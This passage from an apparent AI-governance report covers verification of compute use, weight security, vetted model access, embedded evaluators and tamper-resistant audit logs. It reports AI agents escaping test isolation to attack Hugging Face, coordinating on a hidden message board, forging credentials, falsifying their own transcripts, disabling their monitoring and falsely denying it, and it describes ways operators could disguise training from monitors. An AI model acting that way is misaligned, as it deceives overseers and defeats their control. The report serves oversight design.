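Smaller records allow many more checks. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreports 0.1% of records, however many records there are. With the same number of checks, an operator who misreports 0.01% would escape about three times in four.

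Rounding causes small differences when an auditor repeats training, as it does when repeating compression. The auditor has to allow for these differences, and a dishonest developer can try to hide cheating within the allowance. The developer also won't want to hand over its weights and data. Shavit proposed, as Ansari describes, that both sides agree on a neutral cluster for the checks. These protocols are still at an early stage, and even a perfect one would test only what is in the log. An auditor who suspects that the developer left out a whole run therefore has to measure something the developer can't edit.

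### Measuring the network and the power

One possibility is to record all data entering and leaving the building. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a device on every data cable between the cluster and the outside world. It computes digests of the traffic and sends only those to the auditor, while the operator keeps the contents. The auditor can later choose a digest and require the operator to produce the matching data at a secure facility, where someone repeats the computation. Passive splitters in the optical cables let the operator see exactly what the auditor receives, so the two sides don't have to trust the same processor. The designers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

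The device is meant to stop the results of a hidden training run from leaving by cable without a record. It would not stop the run itself, and it works only if inspectors also watch the building, since someone could carry a disk out.

Electricity use is harder to hide because every operation takes energy, but the amount varies a lot. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per 16-bit operation on NVIDIA's A100, an older AI chip, depending mainly on the numbers involved. An auditor who sees only the meter has to accept any reading that an honest operator might produce, so an operator whose declared work takes little energy can use the difference for undeclared work.

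Kimpson and colleagues express the amount of work that could be hidden as a fraction of the chip's total capacity at the declared precision. Their upper limit is 1.16, which exceeds 1 because hidden work can use a faster number format. In a test, they hid work equal to 0.41 of that capacity while the chip drew no more energy than a run with no hidden work might. The declared work used only 0.216 of capacity, so the chip performed nearly twice as many hidden operations as declared ones.

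The upper limit is pessimistic, since it assumes that hidden operations use only as much energy as multiplying zeros, which achieves nothing. If the auditor can also repeat the declared work, and if hidden work uses as much energy as the measured layers of a real language model, the limit falls to about 0.07. A tighter estimate of the power that idle chips draw lowers it to 0.059. But the auditor also has to know the chip's clock speed, which no deployable method yet reveals. Without it, repeating the work leaves the limit at about 1. A power meter alone is therefore a poor check on how much computing was done.

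Power monitoring may be better at showing what kind of computing is going on. In large training runs, the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and the building's power draw rises and falls with them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that follows this rhythm as it drifts. From five minutes of readings, the software found at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms on 1% of ordinary work. The meter needs to take only two readings a second. Of eight kinds of disguise, one hid training from the software in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a whole day the software still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small experiments, that disguise also made training need 93–267% more computing to reach the same result.

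All the power readings in that study came from a simulation, and other work with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm. Measurements on real hardware have so far covered only single chips. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and made 930 five-second recordings while it ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software distinguished between training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They used an external probe because the operator's own software reads the chip's internal sensors and could invent readings or replay old ones.

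### Kimpson's monitor and its false alarms

Software that learns to detect AI training from examples may miss training that is disguised in a new way. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tried the opposite approach in November. The software learned only the patterns of declared work, which meant reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle, and flagged anything else. It raised an alarm when three of five consecutive five-second windows didn't fit those patterns.

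Kimpson made 23.4 hours of recordings on one H200. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. On a separate test day, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds, although an alarm was already on when 47 of them began. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

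If the rate of one false alarm every 8.8 hours held for every chip, 10,000 chips would raise about 1,100 false alarms an hour (10,000 ÷ 8.8). If an inspector needed ten minutes to look into each, about 190 inspectors would have to be on duty around the clock.

But the estimate of 1,100 an hour is too uncertain to plan around, because it rests on a single alarm. If alarms arrive at random, one in 8.8 hours is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one every two weeks to one every hour and a half (a 95% interval), or about 30 to 6,300 an hour across 10,000 chips. The chip was also idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, and the one alarm came during that time. It generated text for only 0.475 hours, with no alarms. By Kimpson's calculation, that still allows a true rate of up to 6.3 an hour on a busy chip, or 63,000 an hour across the cluster.

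A large training run needs many chips at once, so an inspector could ignore single alarms and respond only when 50 or more start in the same minute. The cluster would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour, or roughly 19 a minute, so that many would almost never start together by chance if the chips were independent. They aren't entirely, since a software update might change the behaviour of all 10,000 together. Operators would have to announce updates in advance, and the inspector would need new recordings afterwards.

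The method has a weakness, which is that the monitor learns what to accept from those recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor raised an alarm during 99.97% of the chip's idle time, which made the mistake obvious. But if the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is recording, the monitor can learn to accept training and raise no alarm. Inspectors should supervise the recording and later test the monitor by running their own training, preferably training that closely resembles the declared work.

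An alarm also shows only that the work differed from the declaration. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip ran undeclared work unrelated to AI. The experiment used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and nobody had tuned the disguises to beat this monitor. The results are a good reason to fund a larger test, but they are far too little evidence to base a treaty on.

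### Counting chips and looking for hidden sites

Every check described so far requires an inspector to know where the chips are. A registry would follow each advanced chip from the factory to the scrapyard, and an inspector could compare it with the chips in the racks. Suppose makers have sold 100,000 chips to one country, and inspectors find 97,000 at declared sites and proof that 500 were destroyed. If the missing 2,500 ran at 400 trillion operations a second, as Alder's chips did, they could perform 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. So an inventory that is 97.5% complete could still miss a training run larger than Alder's.

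Finding the rest mostly takes investigation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining supply-chain records, compulsory reporting, intelligence, power monitoring, short-notice inspections and whistleblowers. Fist and colleagues want US intelligence agencies to start searching now, using tools such as satellite images and infrared sensors, much as they track nuclear material. A site with 10,000 modern GPUs draws some 11 megawatts before cooling, about as much as 9,000 American homes, and must shed the heat. A few hundred chips in an ordinary warehouse would be far easier to miss.

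The internet-governance scholar Milton Mueller argues that AI runs on ordinary distributed computing, so governing it would mean controlling all such computing, which he considers unrealistic. Ansari takes this argument seriously. If training over ordinary internet connections keeps improving, large runs might become physically hard to detect within a decade. But for the next few years, the best chips will come from very few factories, so counting those chips is feasible.

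### The proposed AI Verification Consortium

No organisation is responsible for getting these methods ready. Fist and colleagues propose an AI Verification Consortium, which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would lead together with industry. The consortium would decide what anyone needs to verify and by when, award grants, and run three larger projects.

- **Testbeds.** AI companies would lend or donate hardware, and researchers could prototype verification devices on it, tamper with them and break them. Few can afford the equipment now.
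- **Contests.** Small prizes would go to anyone who solves a well-defined problem, such as identifying workloads from sensor readings. In a bigger contest, each team would get its own cluster of under one megawatt, enough for several hundred GPUs, and sign mock agreements about how to use it. Teams would win money for breaking an agreement without being caught, or for proving that another team had.
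- **A pilot data centre.** This would put the separate devices together in one working building, to see whether they can handle realistic work at a reasonable cost. Intelligence agencies would try to defeat them.

The bigger contest looks the most valuable because it would supply the evidence that the experiments above lack. Kimpson's disguises did not adapt to the monitor, but a team competing for prize money would study the monitor and look for disguises it would miss. The contest would also measure false-alarm rates on hundreds of busy chips over weeks.

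Fist and colleagues say the consortium could begin as a philanthropic project, but they expect the leading companies to cooperate closely only if government leads it. Industry would then help design its own inspections, and might prefer lenient ones. Foreign governments might also distrust devices that American intelligence agencies had helped to test. Publishing the designs and letting foreign teams enter the contest would help with both problems. Fist and colleagues also want two US research funders to run their own programmes: DARPA for complete prototypes and the National Science Foundation for the underlying science. They cite Project Vela as a precedent, in which DARPA's predecessor developed ways to check that the Soviet Union was keeping to the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests.

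### Objections from chip makers and privacy advocates

Chip makers worry about being made to build controls into their products. In August 2025 NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, publicly rejected kill switches and back doors in chips, arguing that hackers and hostile states would find and use them. A log doesn't need a kill switch, so a law could require records while forbidding remote shutdown. That answers only part of the objection, because even a plain meter needs extra keys and firmware that someone could attack. Some designs in Ansari's taxonomy also combine a meter with a licence that stops the chip when it expires, and a later government may be tempted to add the licence once the meter exists.

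Chipmakers would also bear the expense. One design for a built-in meter and off-switch would take up less than 1% of an H100's surface, but Ansari suspects that this estimate leaves too little room for defences against physical attack. Sales abroad could also suffer, because importing countries will resist hardware that gives the exporting country power over them. Meters outside the chip and server logs avoid most of these problems, because they require no change to the chip and the importing country can inspect them itself. It makes sense to require those first and keep on-chip FLOP meters at the research stage for now.

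Privacy advocates could object that the measurements themselves may reveal private information. Gargiulo and Kulp list studies in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and weights, and others in which they reconstructed users' text from signs of which parts of a model were active. A sensitive probe on every chip could be used to spy on companies and their customers. Ansari believes the conflict between perfect privacy and perfect verification is fundamental and that better engineering can't remove it.

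Engineering can still greatly reduce the conflict. The software that looks for the rhythm of training needs only two readings a second from a meter for the whole building, while Gargiulo and Kulp took ten million a second from one chip. Regulators could start with the slow meter and allow a fast probe only where something looks wrong. A sealed machine on the site could hold the raw readings, send out only alarms and digests, and delete the readings after a fixed period.

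Critics also fear that a government could misuse a register of every advanced chip and its owner. Ansari cites Sastry and colleagues, who warn that corrupt or oppressive officials could do this. Sealed machines don't help, because the register is useful only if officials can read it. Leaving out small holdings, such as a university's few dozen chips, would at least keep most researchers off the list, but it would also make it easier to gather a hidden cluster from many small purchases.

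## Controlling and recording access to models and weights

Once training ends, the developer has to control who can access the model. Some engineers need the weight files themselves. Customers only send requests to a server, while outside evaluators and regulators want to examine the model and often the company's internal records. Stolen weight files give a thief the whole model permanently, whereas a stolen customer password works only until someone cancels it.

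| Step | Weight files | Use through a service | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check identity | Named employee with a hardware key and a company machine | Government ID for a person, registration details for an organisation | Named evaluator who discloses financial ties |
| Grant permission | Two people approve each copy | The developer approves a purpose and a level of access | A contract lists the models, data and staff the evaluator may consult |
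| Limit it | Few copies, few people, slow outgoing connections | Expiring credentials, caps on users and spending | Fixed period, company equipment, rules on publication |
| Withdraw it | Cancel the login and delete the copy | Cancel the credentials | Cancel the login |
| Record it | Who copied which digest, where to, and who approved | Evidence shown, decision, credentials issued and cancelled | What the evaluator asked for, received and did not receive |

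### Guarding the weight files

In 2024 RAND published a scale of five security levels for model weights. Each level names the attacker that a developer's defences should stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | $1,000 |
| 2 | A lone professional looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal gang or an insider | $1 million |
| 4 | A leading intelligence agency on a routine operation | $10 million |
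| 5 | A top agency on its highest-priority operation | $1 billion |

A company can probably finish much of the work for the lower levels within months. It can keep the weights on a few monitored systems, reduce the number of people who can copy them, and require a second person's approval. The measures for level 5 take longest because they require changes to buildings and hardware. RAND's proposals include isolated networks for training and research, physical limits on how much data can leave, and a device that uses the weights to answer requests but cannot release them.

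Limiting outgoing data is the easiest of these to add to an existing server. A server that sends 10,000 users 50 tokens a second each, at four bytes a token, needs only 2 megabytes a second. If the company caps the outgoing connection at that rate, a thief needs almost six days to copy a terabyte of weights, which gives the company time to notice.

The special device would take years, as would FLOP meters on chips. But a developer would need it only on servers that hold its most capable models, so three to six years in total is a reasonable guess. In most of the forecasts discussed earlier, highly capable models arrive before then.

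In the meantime, the copy record matters more. An entry might show that Abel copied the files with Alder's digest to a second data centre on 3 March, that Baker approved the copy, and that it must be deleted by 1 June. An auditor can compare these entries with measurements of network traffic. If Alder is one terabyte and two terabytes left the storage system that day, someone has to explain the extra terabyte.

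### Restricted release in 2026

Any Anthropic customer can use Claude Fable 5.2, whose safeguards block or limit risky work in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model, offered to organisations that apply and pass vetting, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. These organisations get lighter safeguards, and Anthropic can withdraw their access to Mythos without cutting them off from Claude Fable 5.2.

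Life scientists and security teams apply through separate programmes. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers for security work:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
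| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An individual applicant must show a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic rejects photocopies and digital IDs, and a contractor, Persona, holds the ID and selfie for it. An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number, and every applicant must describe the intended work. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access also needs independent proof of its competence, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a vulnerability. A company's own red team must name its leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

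Applicants for the two higher tiers must also attest that they run background checks, control their staff's devices and use sign-in methods that resist phishing. These attestations rest only on the applicant's word, so occasional outside checks would strengthen them.

The caps on users reduce the number of people a thief can target. If each user had a 1% chance a year of having their credentials stolen, independently of the others, a team of 25 would have a 22% chance of at least one theft in a year, and a team of 75 would have a 53% chance.

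OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* similarly requires a verifiable identity, an affiliation, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The terms also cover channels for reporting misconduct, regular access reviews, and a named person responsible for insider threats. This tier covers OpenAI's mainline models. Organisations apply separately for GPT-Rosalind, part of its most capable range for biology.

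### Agents that act for a user

Checking a customer once is easier than identifying who is behind each request. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that a training run usually ties one identifiable customer to one long job, while requests to a finished model arrive in huge numbers, often from programs. Many of those programs are now agents. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a finding that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, which are long passwords that programs send with their requests. Only 21.9% give an agent its own identity. With a shared key, the provider can tell which laboratory sent a request, but not which person or agent.

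Suppose a vetted researcher called Baker asks an agent to look for flaws in one program by Friday. The agent should get a credential that names both Baker and the agent, covers only that program and expires on Friday. If the agent starts a second agent to read the manual, the second agent should get permission only to read the manual. Under the principle Otsuka and colleagues describe, each handover may narrow the permission but never widen it.

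OAuth, the usual standard for letting a program act on a person's behalf, works well between Baker and the first agent but doesn't cover longer chains of delegation. A laboratory could get around this by making every new agent request its credential from a central server, which would record each handover. The credential would still only identify the agent, not guarantee what it does, since a malicious web page can redirect an agent with valid credentials.

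People can also use a model indirectly, through a vetted firm. Anthropic requires a security firm to get separate approval before using its access to serve customers. Under the managed-service option, customers receive finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, but never prompt the model or see its raw output.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators used to test mostly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face intrusion, which arose much earlier in development. Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access, but *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the code does not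 specify what this means in practice.

Anthropic has gone furthest towards treating evaluators like staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from METR have company equipment, desks and internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but Sizov's *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"* (2026, in Ukrainian) reports that the company can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

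METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes the evaluators' main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where they have to take its word.

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. In November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that offer access to unfinished models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. METR is to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests.

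Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently, but they can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Sam Altman had promised. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps too much to allow a definite finding.

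Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners have legal powers, and Anthropic's evaluators depend on a contract with the company they assess. Amodei wants a law to include embedded evaluators, and Anthropic aims to publish a proposal on their funding, access and independence by 15 December. Until then, evaluators could keep a dated list of what they request and what the company provides, and deposit a digest of the list outside the company. In a dispute like Apollo's, both sides could then show what changed.

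Evaluators' accounts also need close protection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that its cybersecurity testers work with reduced safeguards, so a tester's stolen login could be more useful to an attacker than an ordinary customer's.

### A thief steals a laboratory's key

Suppose a university security laboratory has Defense Access and creates an API key at 09:00 on Monday. A thief copies the key at 18:00 and first uses it at 02:00 on Tuesday. Several records could reveal the theft:

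- The provider's connection record shows the key in use from an unfamiliar network while the laboratory's server is also using it.
- The laboratory's own record of permissions shows that it issued the key to one server, for work during office hours.
- The bill shows heavy use overnight.
- The stored requests show someone asking about targets that have nothing to do with the laboratory's approved work.

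How long the thief keeps access depends on who reads these records and on how soon the credential expires.

| Arrangement | The thief's access ends | Time available after first use |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-day key, nobody notices | 09:00 the next Monday | 151 hours |
| Seven-day key, the laboratory cancels it on Tuesday morning | 09:15 on Tuesday | 7 hours 15 minutes |
| Seven-day key, software suspends it after an unfamiliar connection | 02:05 on Tuesday | 5 minutes |
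| One-hour credential | 19:00 on Monday at the latest | None |

Anthropic currently limits Defense Access keys to seven days, and from 15 December it will no longer accept static or long-lived keys. It recommends that a server prove its identity to receive a short-lived credential. A copied credential soon expires, but a thief who controls the server can keep requesting new ones until the laboratory shuts the server down.

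OpenAI's biology terms give a customer 24 hours to report suspected unauthorised access. A laboratory should cancel the key before writing the report. Both companies also reserve the right to withdraw access at their discretion.

Withdrawing access doesn't take back what the thief has already learned. Mythos 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, so even a spending cap of $100 would allow up to 2.5 million tokens a day, or several thousand pages. Stored requests show what the thief asked about, but Anthropic keeps them for 30 days by default for Mythos models, so a laboratory that discovers the theft six weeks later may never learn what was taken. Some customers are also exempt from storage, which protects their privacy but would leave investigators with little more than connection records and bills.

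### Why a download is final

If the laboratory had downloaded an open-weight model instead, the thief could copy the files and run them on a private machine, and the developer would have no key to cancel. The developer could delete the download page and publish a warning, but neither would affect existing copies. If 5,000 people download a model on its first day and a tester finds a serious danger on the second, any of them can still share the model.

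Safeguards inside the weights don't solve this because further training can remove them, as Ansari notes. Fifteen of the 20 controls on use that Ansari examined are already based on commercial technology, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The same problem arises when somebody steals the weights of a closed model.

A developer could distribute encrypted weights and release the key only to devices that pass attestation, as in the example in the remote attestation standard. It could later refuse to release the key again, but anyone who had extracted the decrypted weights could publish them for everyone. A model that needs the developer's continuing permission is also no longer open-weight in the usual sense. Developers therefore have to finish the important tests before they publish the weights.

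### Who gets left out

Vetting favours people who already have credentials. An independent researcher can apply for Defense Access but not for the higher tiers. A small testing firm without an accreditation can qualify for Red Team Access only if it has been registered for a year, has two certified testers and can show recent work. OpenAI's biology terms also require the customer to cover claims from third parties if someone misuses its credentials in breach of the terms, a financial risk that a large drug company can bear more easily than a three-person laboratory.

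Foreign researchers face an extra obstacle because the US government influences who gets access. After US export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5, Anthropic restored it for a set of US organisations, with the government's approval. The government also helps review every application for Specialized Access. A hospital in Kenya may need to find the same software flaws as one in Ohio, but US foreign policy could delay its defences.

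The concentration of power is harder to fix. The developer sells the model, writes the entry rules, judges the applicants and can withdraw access, so it could favour its partners or shut out a critic. Vetted companies may also find weaknesses in everybody's software before anyone else can.

Anthropic's main remedy is to share the model's results more widely than the model itself. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes security products that run on Mythos and $35 million in credits for open-source security. The company has also announced an extension of Project Glasswing, its access scheme for defenders, to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. These measures help people who need a program patched, but not independent researchers who want to study the model.

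Universities could sponsor independent researchers and take responsibility for their credentials. Developers could publish their refusal rates by country and size of organisation, and let an outside panel hear appeals. The panel would need to see the evidence and the reason for each refusal, so developers should record both from the first application.

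## Keeping audit trails of what models did

A credential limits what an agent may do, but an investigator also has to find out what it did. Suppose the specialist expecting a summary from Alder Clinic receives another patient's records. The hospital has to find the responsible action among millions, then show that nobody has altered the record of it.

### One entry

The entry for that email might look like this:

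| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Number | 48,213 |
| Time | 3 March 2027, 09:05:12 UTC |
| Model | Digest of Alder Clinic, and of the file with its settings and safeguards |
| Requester | Dr Okafor's account, through agent 17 |
| Permission | Credential 882: read one patient's file and email one specialist, until 17:00 |
| Input | Digest of the request and of the patient's file |
| Tool call | Send email; recipient in full, message as a digest |
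| Result | Allowed; the mail server accepted the message as number 5519 |
| Previous entry | Digest of entry 48,212 |

The logging software signs the entry and puts its digest into entry 48,214. An investigator can use the mail server's message number to find the mail system's own record.

If the software logs an action only after the result comes back, a crash in between leaves no record of the email. It should therefore log everything except the result before the agent acts, then add the result in a second entry. If the second entry is missing, the investigator at least knows that an email may have gone out. The software should also log the actions it blocks, since a series of blocked attempts may be the first sign of trouble.

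*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs and documentation of the system and its tools. The system and tools change less often than the agent's actions, so each log entry needs only a digest of the settings file, provided somebody keeps the file itself. METR has published a list of questions for investigators, summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The questions include which safeguards were active and whether different copies of a model colluded. Investigators can answer the second question only if the log identifies the agent that made a request as well as the person, because agents also take instructions from each other.

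### What the July 2026 records showed

While OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit software flaws, the models' agents attacked Hugging Face. It had meant to keep the agents apart from each other and from the internet. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and METR published an outside investigation of the agents' behaviour. OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and METR's is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

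METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had improvised inside an internal service. The investigators established from these records that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They also traced a sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated from this that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

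Anyone designing a log can learn from the gaps in the transcripts. They gave approximate start and end times but no times for single actions, so METR estimated those and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Most transcripts were missing some activity, partly because an agent's working environment sometimes reset and wiped its recent history. Some agents tried to cause resets on purpose. Agents' names were also unreliable. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents published keys and began signing their messages.

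METR also found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, where an agent had made the record show a different command from the one that ran. The cases METR noticed were small, obvious experiments, though it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts may be consistent if OpenAI was referring only to particular logs, or to changes made after the fact, which METR never saw succeed either. A hash chain would not have caught the false entries, just as it missed the fabrications in Dai and colleagues' experiment. The remedy is a second record made by the machine that runs the command.

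### What OpenAI noticed late

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first message for other agents | Reports no response at the time |
| About 26 May | Reached the internet during training | An internal team saw some of this |
| 27 June | Probed the internal network | Traced an alert to the message board and let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the internal service, which they had controlled for days | Took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
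| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not know |
| 19–20 July | Attacked OpenAI's own systems | Received an alert, stopped the tests and made the connection to Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights the June decision. By then OpenAI had a record of the message board, and some of its staff had looked at it, but the company admits that its incident-response leaders did not understand what the agents' messages meant. A better log would not have fixed that. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying event, and expects them to pause the work if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it made that calculation knowing what to look for.

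Hugging Face's records helped trace the incident to OpenAI's agents, which neither company could have done so quickly from its own log alone. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a concerned customer, unaware that its agents were responsible. Three days later OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server. Dubach, a commentator on the incident, cites Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 recovered agent actions.

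Most of what anyone knows about May comes from OpenAI's later search of its records. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had tended to improvise message boards since at least that month. METR could not investigate this, because the agreed period began on 26 June, and it saw only one transcript from before OpenAI rebuilt the service on 6 July.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

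In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI had no satisfying explanation and thought the behaviour might be no worse than excessive persistence. The motive hardly matters for log design, because if an agent can switch off logging, the log's reliability depends on how the agent interprets its instructions.

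An agent should therefore be able to send entries to the log but not edit or delete them, or pause logging. Changing what the log records should take two people, working from a system the agent can't reach, and the change should itself be logged. If the log stops accepting entries, the agent should stop acting. A fault in the log would then also stop the hospital's email, so the hospital might exempt harmless actions such as looking up a public web page.

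The key that signs log entries needs the same separation. In July, agents obtained a key that the internal service used to sign administrators' credentials, and forged credentials with it. On 19 July, agents running a different model found leftover key material and forged credentials again. OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. A log-signing key kept on that service would have been just as exposed.

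A developer should at least have a separate logging server. A trusted execution environment is better because it also keeps the private key from the operator's staff. However, a hardware failure may destroy that key, so the operator should archive the public key, as with model signatures.

Developers should copy logs off-site quickly. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained enough control to alter it. METR thinks they probably didn't, but can't rule it out. A sensible arrangement is to keep one copy on the logging server and a second with another company whose storage blocks deletion before a set date, and to send a digest of the latest entry to an outsider every hour. An intruder could then rewrite at most the last hour of entries without leaving a mismatch.

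### What to store, and for how long

Times, permissions, tool names and results should go into the log in full, because investigators search by them. Prompts, documents and messages are larger and more private, so the log can hold their digests while the text sits in a separate encrypted store. Nobody can turn a digest back into the text, so a digest alone is of little use to an investigator.

A snooper can recover a short text from its digest by trying every possibility. An eight-digit patient number has only 100 million possible values, so a computer that tries ten million a second will find the match within ten seconds. To prevent this, the software should add a long random number to each text before computing the digest, and keep that number with the text. Deleting both later makes the digest useless to a snooper and leaves the chain of entries intact.

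The July incident suggests how long to keep records. OpenAI's first known trace of agents writing files to the service dates from 20 April, 90 days before the alert of 19 July. With 30-day storage, Anthropic's default for Mythos requests, everything before 19 June would have been lost. Ninety-day storage would have left no margin. It seems reasonable to keep the entries for two years and the full text for 180 days, and to suspend deletion as soon as anyone suspects an incident. The law may set a longer minimum.

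This storage estimate assumes a service that handles a million agent tasks a day. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that averaged 18.54 tool calls per task, and measured their log's capacity with 1,024-byte texts. The estimate also assumes two entries of that size for each call, and 50 kilobytes of full text.

| What the service keeps | Added per day | Kept for | Total |
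|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 38 GB | 2 years | 28 TB |
| Full text | 927 GB | 180 days | 167 TB |
| Full text, for comparison | 927 GB | 2 years | 677 TB |

Two copies of the data in the first two rows take up about 390 terabytes. At an assumed $20 per terabyte a month, storage costs about $7,800 a month, or roughly 0.03 cents per task. Even if agents that read long documents needed ten times as much space, the cost would still be modest. The main reason to delete the text after 180 days is therefore privacy rather than cost.

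### Who reads the log

Reading a log can cost far more than storing it. If METR's 1,300 transcripts averaged five million tokens of four bytes each, they would fill 26 gigabytes, which would cost about 50 cents a month to store at the same price. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of computing credits to analyse its material in six days. OpenAI supplied the credits free.

Three people could not read that much text, so they gave most of it to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. One agent left a lot of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of those they were reading about. METR checked what it could and warns that other errors probably remain. Logs with consistent, searchable fields would have left less to interpret.

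OpenAI decided which records the investigators saw. It agreed to seven questions, first supplied about 285 transcripts that its own search had selected, and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR says OpenAI provided much fuller data when asked and, apart from the exceptions noted in the report, removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, calls the terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wants investigators to have access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, and wants a law to compel it after severe incidents if companies won't offer it.

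The commenter has a point about selection, because an investigator who must ask for each set of records can ask only for those they already know exist. After a serious incident, outsiders should be able to search the entries themselves. Day-to-day access can be much narrower. A patient could see entries about their own data, and the hospital's security staff could search times and tool names. Anyone opening the full text would have to give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the log would record the access.

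### Signed disclosure records

Some AI services promise that even the provider can't read a user's requests, because the model runs in a trusted execution environment. An ordinary audit trail would break that promise. Shiina and colleagues designed a system called CORDE, which keeps user data inside the protected environment unless the system first records its disclosure:

1. The agent wants to send something out, such as a search query.
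2. The system writes the exact contents, the recipient and a reason to a log in a second protected environment.
3. The log confirms that it has stored the record.
4. Only then does the system send the query.
5. The user can later fetch every record about their own data and check the signatures and running numbers.

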